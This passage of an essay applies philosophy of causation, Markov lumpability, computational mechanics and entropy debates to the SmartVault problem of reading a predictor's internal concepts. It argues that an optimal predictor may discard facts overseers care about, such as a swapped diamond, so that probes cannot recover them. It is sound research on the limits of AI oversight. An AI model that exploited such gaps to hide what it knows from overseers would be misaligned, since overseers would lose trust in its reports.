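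The length of a translation therefore depends on the variables it starts from. A concept that is simple for people may take a long list to express in the predictor's terms, and the reverse is possible too. But even a peculiar vocabulary may be easy to translate. For example, a translator who knows the date can turn grue and bleen into green and blue in one line.

Sober also made a point about probability that limits the optimistic reading of Kim's dilemma. Let *L* be all the physical facts at one moment, *H* the high-level facts at that moment, and *H*′ some high-level fact later on. Then:

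Pr(*H*′ | *L* and *H*) = Pr(*H*′ | *L*)

If the physical facts *L* fix the high-level facts *H*, anyone who knows *L* could already be certain of *H*, so learning *H* can't change any probability. A predictor with complete physical information and unlimited computing power would therefore gain no accuracy from having a concept of money, because it could forecast every payment by tracking the particles.

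High-level facts alone generally leave something out. Suppose that all cigarettes contain one of two ingredients that cause cancer, *A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub>, found only in cigarette smoke. The risk for smokers in general is the average of the two risks, weighted by how many people smoke each kind:

Pr(cancer | smoker) = Pr(cancer | *A*<sub>1</sub>) Pr(*A*<sub>1</sub> | smoker) + Pr(cancer | *A*<sub>2</sub>) Pr(*A*<sub>2</sub> | smoker)

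Suppose *A*<sub>1</sub> carries a risk of 20% and *A*<sub>2</sub> a risk of 10%. If half of smokers inhale *A*<sub>1</sub> and the other half *A*<sub>2</sub>, the overall risk is 15%. A predictor that distinguishes the ingredients will do better than one that uses only whether someone smokes. If manufacturers change the mix, the 15% will be wrong, but the risk for each ingredient will still be right. Training therefore favours the finer variables here. This needn't worry an overseer, who can recover "smoker" as "*A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub>", but that would be harder with a million ingredients.

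Real concepts probably fall in between. Fodor expected the laws of economics and psychology to have exceptions, which the physical details explain. A predictor trained for accuracy does better if it learns both the law and as many exceptions as its data reveal. It could well end up with a mixture of general rules and special cases, which sounds much like the messy mismatch that most worried Christiano and colleagues.

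Still, no real predictor has all the physical facts. It has to forecast new cases from a finite set of examples. Sober says that when two theories fit such data about equally well, the more unified one can often be expected to predict better. When the question is which theory explains better, he thinks unity is only a matter of taste. Training a predictor is much more like choosing a theory on limited evidence than like explaining something already known, so there is real pressure to unify, but its strength depends on the data. For example, a predictor trained on a million payments in banknotes and none in any other form could forecast banknote payments very well using only facts about banknotes.

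Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are similarly tolerant of different explanations of neural networks. Researchers who try to split a network's activations into separate "features" find more or fewer of them depending on how they set up their tools. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true set of features, although many researchers take this variation as a sign that they haven't found it yet. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. If so, failing to find "diamond" in one set of features is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. But a network can have many good descriptions, none of which use human concepts.

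### When the high-level variable is the better cause

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the target's redness caused the peck than that its scarlet shade did, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Saying that the target's having a colour caused the peck would be too broad, since she ignores green targets. Yablo calls a cause "proportional" when it is neither too specific nor too broad for its effect.

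*Proportionality* (2021), a blog post by James Woodward, treats proportionality as a matter of degree. The claim that any coloured target makes Sophie peck is false, because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist. The claim that scarlet targets make her peck is true but less informative, because it leaves out dependences that do exist. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had shown why proportionality can't be a condition of truth. Suppose *Y* depends on *X*, and *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22. It would be odd to deny that setting *X* to 3 caused *Y* to be 6 just because setting it to 22 would have done the same.

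A predictor benefits from the proportional variable only if its data are varied enough. If every red target in the recordings is scarlet, "scarlet" and "red" predict Sophie's pecking equally well. Once crimson targets appear, a predictor that uses "red" needs only one rule, instead of a separate rule for each shade.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objected that the search for proportional causes can end in explanations so general that they are nearly empty. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her or stimulates her in some other way. "The target was red, or someone tickled her, or someone stimulated her in some other way" covers every case, so it seems more proportional than "the target was red". Woodward replied that this disjunction combines variables that an experimenter can set separately. An experimenter can tickle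 Sophie whatever the colour of the target, and a blindfold would stop her responding to red but not to tickling. A model that merges the three variables can't represent this. Merging scarlet and crimson into red avoids the problem, because they are values of a single variable and a target can't be both all over.

This reply matters for concepts such as "the diamond is secure", which might mean that the lock works and the guard is awake. A predictor that forecasts the effects of actions should represent the lock and the guard separately, because an action can affect one without the other. It would then have no single variable for security, but this is as harmless as having no variable for the diamond's location.

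Woodward also gave a condition under which a forecaster can ignore the low-level details. Let *X* be a few high-level variables, *Y* a much larger set of low-level ones, and *E* the effect of interest. Suppose that changes in *X* and changes in *Y* both affect *E*, but that once someone has set *X* to a particular value, no further change in *Y* compatible with that value affects *E*. *Y* is then conditionally irrelevant to *E*, given *X*. For example, once Sophie's target is red, its exact shade makes no difference to whether she pecks.

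Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realizability. A property is multiply realizable if more than one arrangement can produce it. Conditional irrelevance also requires all of those arrangements to have the same effect on *E*. Where this holds exactly, a predictor of *E* can keep *X* and discard *Y* without losing accuracy.

High-level theories are often only approximately independent of lower-level detail. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), Woodward's comments on a book by the philosopher Robert Batterman, gives the example of the equations for flowing liquids, which require a few numbers from the molecular level, such as viscosity, but not the positions of the molecules. Woodward calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can do without information from other levels, and argues that this is largely separate from whether it reduces to them. A theory can therefore be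 both autonomous and reducible. That would be the best case for an overseer, because the high-level variable would be useful to the predictor and people could find it with a short bridge law.

Whether a variable is a good one depends on the choice of *E*. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that total cholesterol, which has no definite effect on heart disease, would be a good variable for any disease that depended only on the total. In the SmartVault, suppose that *E* is the next hour of footage from one camera. If the thing on the stand looks and behaves exactly like the diamond on camera, whether it is real makes no difference to the footage. Conditional irrelevance then permits the predictor to discard the fact the owner cares about. That fact becomes relevant again if *E* includes an honest jeweller's report next week.

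### Cruelty and consent

The presence of a diamond affects what a scale reads and how thieves and insurers behave. Evaluative concepts, which people use to judge things as good or bad, are a harder case. Kim observed that most people would agree that words like "good" and "right" are meaningful, but philosophers disagree about whether goodness and rightness exist as properties. If they don't, even a perfect model of the world could omit variables for them, except perhaps to predict what people say and do.

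John McDowell, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), accepted that two acts can't differ in whether they are cruel unless they also differ in some other way. But he argued that there may be no way to group the cruel acts in non-evaluative terms. Someone might be cruel by kicking a dog, withholding a letter or laughing at the wrong moment. A person who didn't share the concerns behind the word could study a long list of such acts and still not know which other acts belonged on it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts.

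McDowell's claim goes further than Fodor's claim about money. Payments have no common physical description, but an economist can say what money does without caring about it. If McDowell is right, people can see what cruel acts have in common only from within an outlook in which cruelty matters. A translation from a predictor's variables into "cruel" might then be no shorter than a list of cases, and the list would never be complete.

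Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that nobody could learn the word "cruelty" if cruel acts had nothing in common that could be described without evaluative words. Children meet a limited number of examples, then apply the word to new cases in ways that other people mostly accept. Without a shared descriptive pattern, a child who had mastered the first thousand examples would have no basis for judging the next, and would be right only by luck. So there must be such a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

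Even if children learn to recognise cruelty itself, as a defender of McDowell can answer, the information reaches them as light and sound, and a physical process in their brains leads from there to the word. Some finite mechanism therefore sorts the cases. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A bridge law of that size would be absurdly long by the standards of chemistry, but far shorter than a table with 10<sup>90</sup> rows. The worst possibility in Shannon's theorem therefore doesn't arise for cases that people can judge from what they see and hear.

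The argument from learning shows less about the acts themselves. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many patterns, and children settle on roughly the same one partly because they all feel pain, notice other people's intentions and dislike being laughed at. A learner without these dispositions could see the same examples and learn a different pattern.

So the pattern might lie in human responses. Substances that make people sick have little in common chemically, and the short way to describe them is by that effect. Perhaps cruel acts are, roughly, those that would horrify people in a certain way if they understood what was happening. The argument from learning doesn't rule this out, since people's responses are also describable facts. It is also close to McDowell's own later view. In 1985 he compared values to colours, which we can't make sense of without mentioning how things look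 to us.

The condition "if they understood what was happening" is important because, as with the diamond, a probe trained on how people actually respond to footage would learn what upsets viewers and miss a cruelty that the system had disguised.

Consent seems to have more structure than cruelty. A patient may consent with a signature, a word or a nod, but the same nod is not consent if somebody is threatening them. Whether the patient has consented depends on what they understood, whether they could have refused, and what counts as agreement where they live. Like money, consent has a role in people's dealings with one another, and it supports generalizations. For example, patients who didn't consent are more likely to feel betrayed, complain to the hospital and avoid the surgeon afterwards. Whether the patient consented is a much better predictor of these reactions than whether they signed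 or nodded.

Whether the patient consented hardly matters for forecasting footage of the operation, because the surgeon's hands move the same way regardless. Representing consent would do little to improve the predictions of a model trained only on such footage. It would help much more if the model also had to forecast next month's conversations and lawsuits.

The extreme case is a predictor that never models people, such as one trained only on readings from the valves and tanks of a chemical plant. It might forecast exactly when a gas will escape and where it will drift. If cruelty is a pattern in human responses, translating this predictor's variables into "cruel" requires a model of how people respond, which overseers can't extract from the predictor's internals. They would have to recover its forecast for the gas and judge the outcome themselves. They could do this for a leak that will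 reach a village, as long as they know where the village is. But they couldn't learn from the predictor whether the villagers had agreed to take the risk, because nothing in its data depends on that. Predictors trained on human writing differ because the text includes both acts and people's reactions to them.

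## Coarse-graining and which high-level variables have laws of their own

If a target is red, its exact shade makes no difference to whether Sophie the pigeon pecks, so a forecaster needs to record only that it is red. For systems that change over time, this idea has an exact mathematical form, which can be used to identify the high-level variables that obey laws of their own. A predictor could use those variables without tracking the detail underneath.

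A coarse-graining is a function *f* that groups the detailed states of a system into high-level states. If *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the detailed state at time *t*, the high-level state is *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*(*X*<sub>*t*</sub>). One coarse-graining groups the SmartVault's states by whether the diamond is in the room, and another groups them by whether the number of dust grains in the room is even. The number of possible coarse-grainings grows quickly with the number of states, from 52 for five states to 115,975 for ten.

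### When a group obeys its own law

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose a chain has three states, with *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> in group *A* and *b* alone in group *B*. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> each move to *b* with probability 0.2 at each step, group *A* has a law of its own, because a system in *A* leaves with probability 0.2 regardless of which of the two states it is in, how it got there or how often it switches between them.

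Now suppose that *a*<sub>2</sub> moves to *b* with probability 0.6 instead. If *w* is the probability that a system in *A* is in *a*<sub>1</sub>, its chance of leaving *A* is:

0.2*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*)

The chance of leaving *A* can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how likely the system is to be in *a*<sub>1</sub> rather than *a*<sub>2</sub>, which the groups hide. It also changes over time. Suppose the system starts in *a*<sub>1</sub> or *a*<sub>2</sub> with equal probability and never switches directly between them. Its chance of leaving at the first step is 0.4. If it stays, it is more likely to be in *a*<sub>1</sub>, which is harder to leave, so the chance falls to 0.33 at the next step, then to 0.28, and eventually approaches 0.2. To forecast well from the groups alone, one has to remember how long the system has been in *A*.

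A Markov chain is lumpable under a grouping if, for any two groups, every state in one has the same total probability of moving into the other. Only the first version of the example is lumpable. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call lumpability "the exception and not the rule", because most groupings turn a Markov chain into a process with memory.

"The diamond is in the room" probably fails the test, because a diamond tied to a thief's fishing line is more likely to go missing than one bolted to its stand. A predictor does better if it tracks these two states separately, as with the two ingredients in cigarette smoke. An overseer can recover the original concept by joining the states with "or", as long as there aren't too many of them.

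### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues compare a high-level process that has its own law to software. When a computer runs the command "c = a + b", the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They define three ways a high-level process *Z* can be self-contained like this.

*Informational closure* is about prediction. *Z* has it if its own past carries as much information about its future as the full detailed past does:

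*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*)

The lumpable version of the example satisfies this. In the other version, suppose a forecaster knows only that the system is in *A*, with *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> equally likely. Learning which of the two states it is in would give them about 0.12 bits of information about whether it leaves *A* at the next step.

*Causal closure* compares two ways of grouping histories. The first puts possible histories of *Z* in the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same forecast for *Z*. The second groups the detailed histories of *X* in the same way, by their forecasts for *Z*. *Z* is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. The history of *Z* then captures every difference that matters to its future, so an experimenter who wants to steer *Z* gains nothing by controlling the detail in *X*.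 Rosas and colleagues add that this guarantee about interventions holds only if *X* describes the system fully. Otherwise, the classes are just the best available guess at the causes.

A process's classes of histories, together with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the simplest machine that could generate it. *Z* is *computationally closed* if merging states of the machine for *X* produces the machine for *Z*. A scientist will then reach the same theory whether they simplify the data before looking for a theory or find the detailed theory and simplify that.

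Informational and causal closure are equivalent. Rosas and colleagues also proved that when a coarse-graining groups present states, as in the examples here, either one implies computational closure. But computational closure doesn't imply the other two. Consider a chain with four states, where states 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4. Put 1 and 2 in group *A*, and 3 and 4 in group *B*. If all four starting states are equally likely, the sequence of *A*s and *B*s is statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. The simplest machine for a fair coin has one state. Merging all the states of any machine also leaves one state, so the grouping is computationally closed. But it isn't informationally closed, because the detailed state determines the next letter, with 1 and 3 always leading to *A* and 2 and 4 always leading to *B*.

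Someone who watched only the letters would have a correct and very simple theory, but they couldn't tell from the sequence that the hidden detail determined every outcome. Their theory would also depend on how the chain started. If an experimenter puts the chain in state 1, the next letter will certainly be *A*. By contrast, the law of a lumpable group holds for any starting probabilities.

The Ehrenfest model of a gas is lumpable. It has *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the first chamber holds *z* molecules, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. These probabilities depend on *z* but not on which molecules are in the first chamber, so the number of molecules there has its own law. With 40 molecules, tracking only this number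 reduces about a trillion detailed states to 41.

Neural networks can have closed variables too. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory that stores patterns and tends to restore a pattern when given a damaged version of it. Rosas and colleagues measure how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. These similarities determine the probabilities for what every neuron does next, so they are closed, even though no single neuron stands for a pattern. Researchers know which variables to measure in a Hopfield network because its designer chose the patterns. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems, mainly because the machines may be too large to estimate.

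### Closed variables that nobody asked for

Suppose the detailed state of a system is a pair (*U*, *V*), where *U* records whether the diamond is in the room and *V* records the colour of a traffic light across town. Each follows its own Markov chain without affecting the other. We can therefore drop either variable and still have a closed description of the other, with its own law. Closure alone gives no reason to prefer the description with the diamond, and a predictor trained only to forecast the light doesn't need to represent the diamond.

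Some closed descriptions are trivial. If every state is in a single group, the prediction that the system will stay in that group is always correct. Pure noise is also closed, since no further detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues filter these out by comparing the machines instead of the variables. They count a machine with one state as trivial, which excludes both noise and the single group. They also count two exact copies of a process as one. The diamond and the traffic light both pass this filter.

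Other closed variables are real but strange. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours currently contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Every cell contributes to three new values, so the parity of the total number of 1s (whether it is odd or even) never changes. This law is very simple, but a person watching the cells would be unlikely to notice it. If all patterns are equally likely, a linear probe couldn't read the parity from the cells either.

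A closed description can also leave out what people care about most. In some simulations of refugees moving between camps, the number of people in each camp is closed, so a modeller can forecast those numbers without following any individual. This takes much less computation, because the amount depends mainly on the number of camps instead of the number of refugees. But a modeller can't tell from these numbers whether a child is in the same camp as her parents.

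### Starting from a question

Another way to choose a coarse-graining is to start from what someone wants to know. In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) describe a scientist who first chooses a quantity to forecast, a measure of error, and how much weight to give each future moment. The scientist then looks for a map that compresses the detailed state, a rule for how the compressed state changes, and a map from the compressed state to the forecast. The best combination of these has the lowest total penalty for error, measurement and computation.

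They give the example of a flock of birds. Its detailed state consists of the position and velocity of every bird, which is 6,000 numbers for 1,000 birds. If the scientist only wants to predict where the centre of the flock will be, 15 numbers describing its current centre, total momentum and rough shape might be enough. Those 15 numbers don't record whether a particular bird is injured, so a scientist who wanted to know that would need a different compression.

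Sometimes the best compression has no variable for the quantity it forecasts. In another of their examples, a partition slides slowly along a cylinder with gas on either side. If the scientist knows the cylinder's dimensions and each gas's initial temperature and pressure, the partition's position is enough to calculate both temperatures and both pressures, so the compressed state is a single number, the position. It forecasts temperature perfectly until someone lights a flame under the cylinder, which it cannot represent. Similarly, a predictor trained on recordings in which nothing unusual happens could answer correctly about a concept by tracking something that merely accompanies it.

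*A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) says of the same framework that if accuracy were the only aim, it would be best not to compress. Compression is useful only because measuring and computing take resources.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, extends the idea to a whole list of questions. Given a summary *a* of a system, he fills in the missing detail with *m*(*a*), the most uncertain probability distribution that is consistent with the summary. He then compares the answer that each question *Q* gets from *m*(*a*) with the answer it gets from the system's true distribution *p*(*x*). The average difference measures how much the summary "leaks":

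leakage = Σ<sub>*Q*</sub> *p*(*Q*) · *D*[*Q*(*p*(*x*)) ‖ *Q*(*m*(*a*))]

Here *p*(*Q*) is the weight given to each question, and *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. A summary that leaks nothing for one list of questions may leak badly for another, and a predictor's training data act as such a list.

People's own coarse-grainings also reflect their questions and limits. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that anyone can follow two colliding marbles, but when a bag of marbles spills, people switch to thinking about the pile and its average speed. They switch because they can't attend to hundreds of marbles at once, so a predictor without that limit would have less reason to represent the pile. But Lange and Kording also observe that people design much of their environment to suit the way they think. A light switch, for instance, has one obvious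 effect. A predictor of what happens in houses therefore has good reason to learn some of the variables that people use.

### Whether the choice is objective

If the right coarse-graining depends on the question, high-level variables might seem to be no more than a matter of taste. Physicists have a long-running version of this dispute, about the entropy of a gas. A litre of gas at 0°C and normal pressure contains about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but engineers describe it with a few numbers, such as its temperature, pressure and volume. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy depends on this kind of description. For a gas in the detailed state *X*, it is:

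*S*<sub>B</sub>(*X*) = *k* log vol Γ(*X*)

Γ(*X*) is the set of all detailed states that look the same as *X* on a large scale, vol is the volume of that set in the space of possible states, and *k* is a constant. The entropy is high when a great many arrangements of the molecules fit the same large-scale description. Josiah Willard Gibbs defined entropy for a probability distribution *ρ* over detailed states:

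*S*<sub>G</sub>(*ρ*) = −*k* ∫ *ρ*(*x*) log *ρ*(*x*) d*x*

The Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies are almost equal for a gas in equilibrium, but they can differ while the gas is changing. When a gas spreads into an empty box, its Boltzmann entropy rises. Its Gibbs entropy stays constant, because the exact laws of motion move probability around without spreading it over a larger volume of phase space. The Gibbs entropy can rise if physicists average *ρ* over small regions, which is another coarse-graining. But as *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) stresses, averaging only makes a rise possible. Whether the entropy does rise under a given coarse-graining depends on the gas.

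The physicist Edwin Jaynes wrote in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965) that entropy is "a property, not of the physical system, but of the particular experiments" that people choose to perform (quoted with approval in *What is Information?*, 2016). In 1992, he illustrated this with two imaginary kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. Mixing them has no measurable effect, so chemists say that the entropy doesn't change. Then someone discovers a solvent, "whifnium", that dissolves one kind but not the other. An engineer can use it to get work from the mixing, about 3,400 joules for a mole of each gas at room temperature. Chemists now have to say that mixing raises the entropy, although the molecules move exactly as they did before.

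Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues object to treating entropy as a measure of someone's ignorance in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019). Suppose a sealed room contains a battery-powered heater, and nobody outside knows whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is either low or high, but an observer who thinks the two cases equally likely will calculate a Gibbs entropy about halfway between, which is wrong in both. They also ask whether heat flowed from cold things to hot ones before there were people to have beliefs about it. Shalizi and Moore joke in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, on this view, an ice cube melts because someone has become ignorant enough of it.

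These are good objections to the idea that entropy depends on what somebody believes, but they don't answer the argon example, in which entropy depends on which variables somebody can control. Goldstein and colleagues accept something similar. They agree that physicists have some freedom in deciding which states "look the same", though they think this freedom matters less as the number of particles grows. When the philosopher David Wallace complained that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective too, they replied that Boltzmann's entropy gives an objective answer to a question that interests human beings. Grad (1961) had already argued that one object may have many worthwhile entropies, depending on what the investigator is studying and how precisely. The argument continues, and *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) again treats entropy as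 a measure of ignorance.

A more ambitious reply is that the physics of the gas determines which variables are useful. A molecule of air has several billion collisions a second, and each one multiplies a small error in its direction roughly a hundredfold. Even a forecast that started with the direction known to one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would fail after about ten collisions, within a few nanoseconds. But the total energy of a gas in a sealed and insulated container doesn't change. So anybody who wants to forecast the gas a second ahead has to rely on its energy, its volume and the number of molecules, whatever their interests are. Jaynes gave a related argument in 1985, quoted by Millidge, that if an experiment gives the same result every time, the details that nobody controlled can't matter to that result.

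Shalizi and Moore quantify this for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. Specifying the gas's internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and 87% of that information helps to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the detailed state takes 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, and only about half of them help to predict the detailed state a nanosecond later, a millionth as far ahead.

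Whether a high-level variable helps predict its own future depends on how far ahead one looks. Shalizi and Moore note that yearly measurements of the pressure and energy of a litre of gas would be useless for predicting the next ones. By contrast, in materials called spin glasses, whose atoms act as tiny magnets pulling against one another, some arrangements can persist for geological ages. The same fluid can also have several good descriptions, such as one that gives the density at each point and another that gives only totals. Shalizi and Moore say that these coexist because they are used to answer different questions.

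They answer that macrostates, the groups that physicists use, are partly subjective and partly objective. An observer begins with the variables they can measure and care about. If past values help to predict future ones even when the present values are known, the observer adds variables until the past values no longer help. For example, how a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been exposed to before, but a physicist who also measures its magnetization can ignore that history. The observer chooses the starting variables, and the physics determines what they have to add. This is a plausible account of the gas, and it suggests that two predictors trained on the same observations would need to keep the same information, though not necessarily in the same form.

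It is less reassuring about the SmartVault. Collisions scramble the paths of argon molecules but never turn one kind of argon into the other, so the difference between the two kinds lasts as long as the gas does. Chemists missed it anyway, because without whifnium it affected nothing they measured. The difference between a diamond and a good fake may likewise last without affecting the footage.

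## What an optimal predictor keeps and what it discards

An observer of a gas can keep adding variables until the gas's history no longer improves the forecast. Mathematicians can describe exactly where this process ends for any stream of observations. It ends at the smallest memory that forecasts as well as the complete record. A perfect predictor can discard everything else, including some information that may matter a great deal to people.

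### The smallest memory that is enough

Suppose a light either flashes or stays dark each second. After a dark second it flashes with probability one half, and after a flash it always stays dark. Anyone forecasting the light needs to know only what it did in the last second. All histories that end in darkness give one forecast, and all histories that end in a flash give another. These two classes are the causal states of the light. In symbols, histories *h* and *h*′ share a causal state if, for every possible future *f*:

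*P*(*f* | *h*) = *P*(*f* | *h*′)

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states predict as well as the entire history and that no equally accurate set of classes needs less memory, measured by the entropy of the classes. They also proved that any set that matches the causal states in both accuracy and memory groups histories in the same way, except perhaps for histories with zero probability. The light is dark two-thirds of the time, so its causal states need 0.92 bits. Classifying histories by their last two seconds gives three equally common classes, which need 1.58 bits and predict no better.

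In the proof, a rival that puts histories from two causal states into one class has to blend two different forecasts. The blend is more uncertain than the separate forecasts are on average, so the rival predicts worse. An equally accurate rival can therefore split causal states but never merge them. Its classes then determine the causal state, so it stores at least as much information as the causal states do.

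Causal states are also easy to update, because the current state and the next observation together determine the next state. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) still presents them as the exact solution to finding the smallest optimal predictor.

The definition covers futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor with a shorter horizon can merge more histories, since it can ignore differences that appear only later. A model that only forecasts the next hour could discard information that will make no visible difference for a week. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states, despite their name, predict what would happen under interventions only if the observations describe the system fully. A camera in a vault does not provide such a full description.

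A belief state is a different kind of summary. It consists of the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of a process, given what they have seen. Suppose that one stone in 1,000 is a fake left by a thief, and that the lights go out during half of all thefts but on only 1% of quiet nights. After a blackout, an observer should raise the probability of a fake from 0.1% to about 4.8%. The general rule for an action *a* followed by an observation *y* is:

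*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*s*′) = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*y*, *s*′ | *a*, *s*) *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*)

Here *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) is the old probability of hidden state *s*, and *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Researchers have found belief states inside trained transformers, but belief states can contain more than prediction requires. If nothing the observer will ever see depends on whether the stone is fake, then believing there is a 0.1% chance that it's fake gives the same forecasts as believing there is a 4.8% chance, and both beliefs fall into the same causal state.

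### An AI in a vat

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply these ideas to testing an AI agent in a simulated world before its release. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, which receives its signals from a computer and cannot tell that it has no body. An agent likewise cannot detect a simplification that leaves its observations unchanged, so the simulation only has to reproduce what they call the interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Many different world models can generate the same interface.

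In one example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A world model that tracks the order of the cards needs 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. A model that only counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle needs roughly 13<sup>2</sup>, or 169. Counting is enough until the robot reaches the end of the deck and the cards repeat. To predict exactly after that, a model must also remember the order of the colours, but it still needs fewer than 10,000 states, none of which identifies the queen of hearts.

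An engineer can shrink a large model by merging states that behave alike. Two states are equivalent if, for every action the agent can take, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and the next group of states. Computer scientists call this grouping a bisimulation. It resembles lumping a Markov chain, except that the condition must hold for every action and the merged model must still produce the right outcomes.

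Merging states does not always produce the smallest possible model. An engineer who starts from two different simulations of the same interface may end up with two different models that can't be reduced further by merging, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest. But they prove that every predictive model of an interface reduces to the same minimal one, called the ε-transducer. A model is predictive if its states contain no information about the future beyond what the history provides. The states of the ε-transducer are causal states defined over histories that include actions.

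Each state of a predictive model gives the same forecasts as the histories that lead to it. Merging all the states with identical forecasts leaves one state for each distinct forecast. The interface alone determines those forecasts, so the result is the same whichever model we start with.

This result supports the case for convergence, because two perfect predictors with the same actions and observations must preserve the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. Both therefore contain the information for any concept that those distinctions determine, though perhaps not in a form an overseer can easily read. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they contain the information for other concepts.

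### Smaller models with negative probabilities

Rosas and colleagues can often shrink a model further by allowing its "probabilities" to be negative. Suppose an agent receives boxes that are red or blue inside and either heavy or light. Each box has a label showing which of the four kinds it is. The agent can open a box or weigh it, but either test destroys the box. An ordinary model needs four states to store the label.

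However, the forecasts for a red, heavy box equal those for a red, light box plus those for a blue, heavy box, minus those for a blue, light box. If the agent opens the red, heavy box, the chance of finding red is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the agent weighs it, the chance that it is heavy is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. So a model needs only three states, one for each of the other boxes, if it is allowed to represent the red, heavy box by giving those states weights of 1, 1 and −1.

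All the forecasts are correct, but a probability of −1 that the box is blue and light has no meaning, and no one can run the model by drawing its states at random. Rosas and colleagues conclude that engineers must trade efficiency against interpretability. The tradeoff may be less severe for an overseer than for someone building a simulation. In the example, the weights on the red states add up to 1, which correctly identifies the box as red. The weights still contain any fact that changes a forecast, because they still produce that forecast.

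Neural networks appear to use compact forms like these. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on several artificial processes, including two that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate. A linear map from the networks' activations recovered the states of the smallest generalised model almost exactly. An overseer may therefore be wrong to expect every number in a network to be the probability of some situation.

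### The swapped diamond

Suppose the SmartVault's camera records a thief replacing the diamond with a fake that will look and behave exactly like it in all later footage. On another night, it records the thief picking up the diamond, examining it and putting it back. An observer tracking the stone would believe the diamond was gone after the first recording and still there after the second. But an optimal predictor would make the same forecasts for all later images after either recording, so both histories lead to the same causal state.

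The minimal predictor merges them. It may have forecast the theft frame by frame, but once the thief has gone, its state carries no information about whether the theft took place. This is an omission in the strongest sense distinguished earlier, because the fact is missing from the state and even a better probe could not recover it.

The owner wants to know about the past, but a memory built for prediction keeps only the information about the past that helps predict the future. Rosas and colleagues propose separate models for tracing a bad outcome back to its origins, which calculate the probabilities of earlier states from the actions and outcomes that followed. These models are limited by the later evidence. If all later footage is the same with or without a swap, it gives no reason to revise the initial probability that a swap happened.

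The minimal model must keep a distinction that some possible action could reveal, because histories share a causal state only if they give the same forecasts for every sequence of actions. If the system can scratch the stone and film the result, the two nights lead to different states, even if it never does so. But a trained network learns from the actions in its data. If nobody in the data ever scratched a stone, training does not reward the network for predicting what would happen.

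### What it costs to forget

Suppose that an appraiser tests the stone on camera in a small share *q* of episodes, chosen without regard to whether the stone is real. Let *s* be the share of episodes in which a thief has swapped it. A predictor that remembers the swap knows what the test will show. One that has forgotten can do no better than give a fake the probability *s*. When a test takes place, its uncertainty about the result is:

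*H*(*s*) = −*s* log<sub>2</sub> *s* − (1 − *s*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *s*)

Both predictors are equally unsure whether the appraiser will come, and forgetting costs nothing when there is no test. The average cost of forgetting is therefore:

cost per episode = *q* × *H*(*s*)

Let the appraiser come in 1% of episodes, so *q* = 0.01. If half of the stones are fakes, *H*(*s*) is 1 bit and forgetting costs 0.01 bits per episode. If only one stone in 1,000 is a fake, then:

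*H*(0.001) = 0.001 × 9.966 + 0.999 × 0.00144 ≈ 0.0114 bits

The extra loss from forgetting falls to about 0.0001 bits per episode. When a test exposes a fake, the forgetful predictor's loss is nearly 10 bits, but this happens only once in 100,000 episodes.

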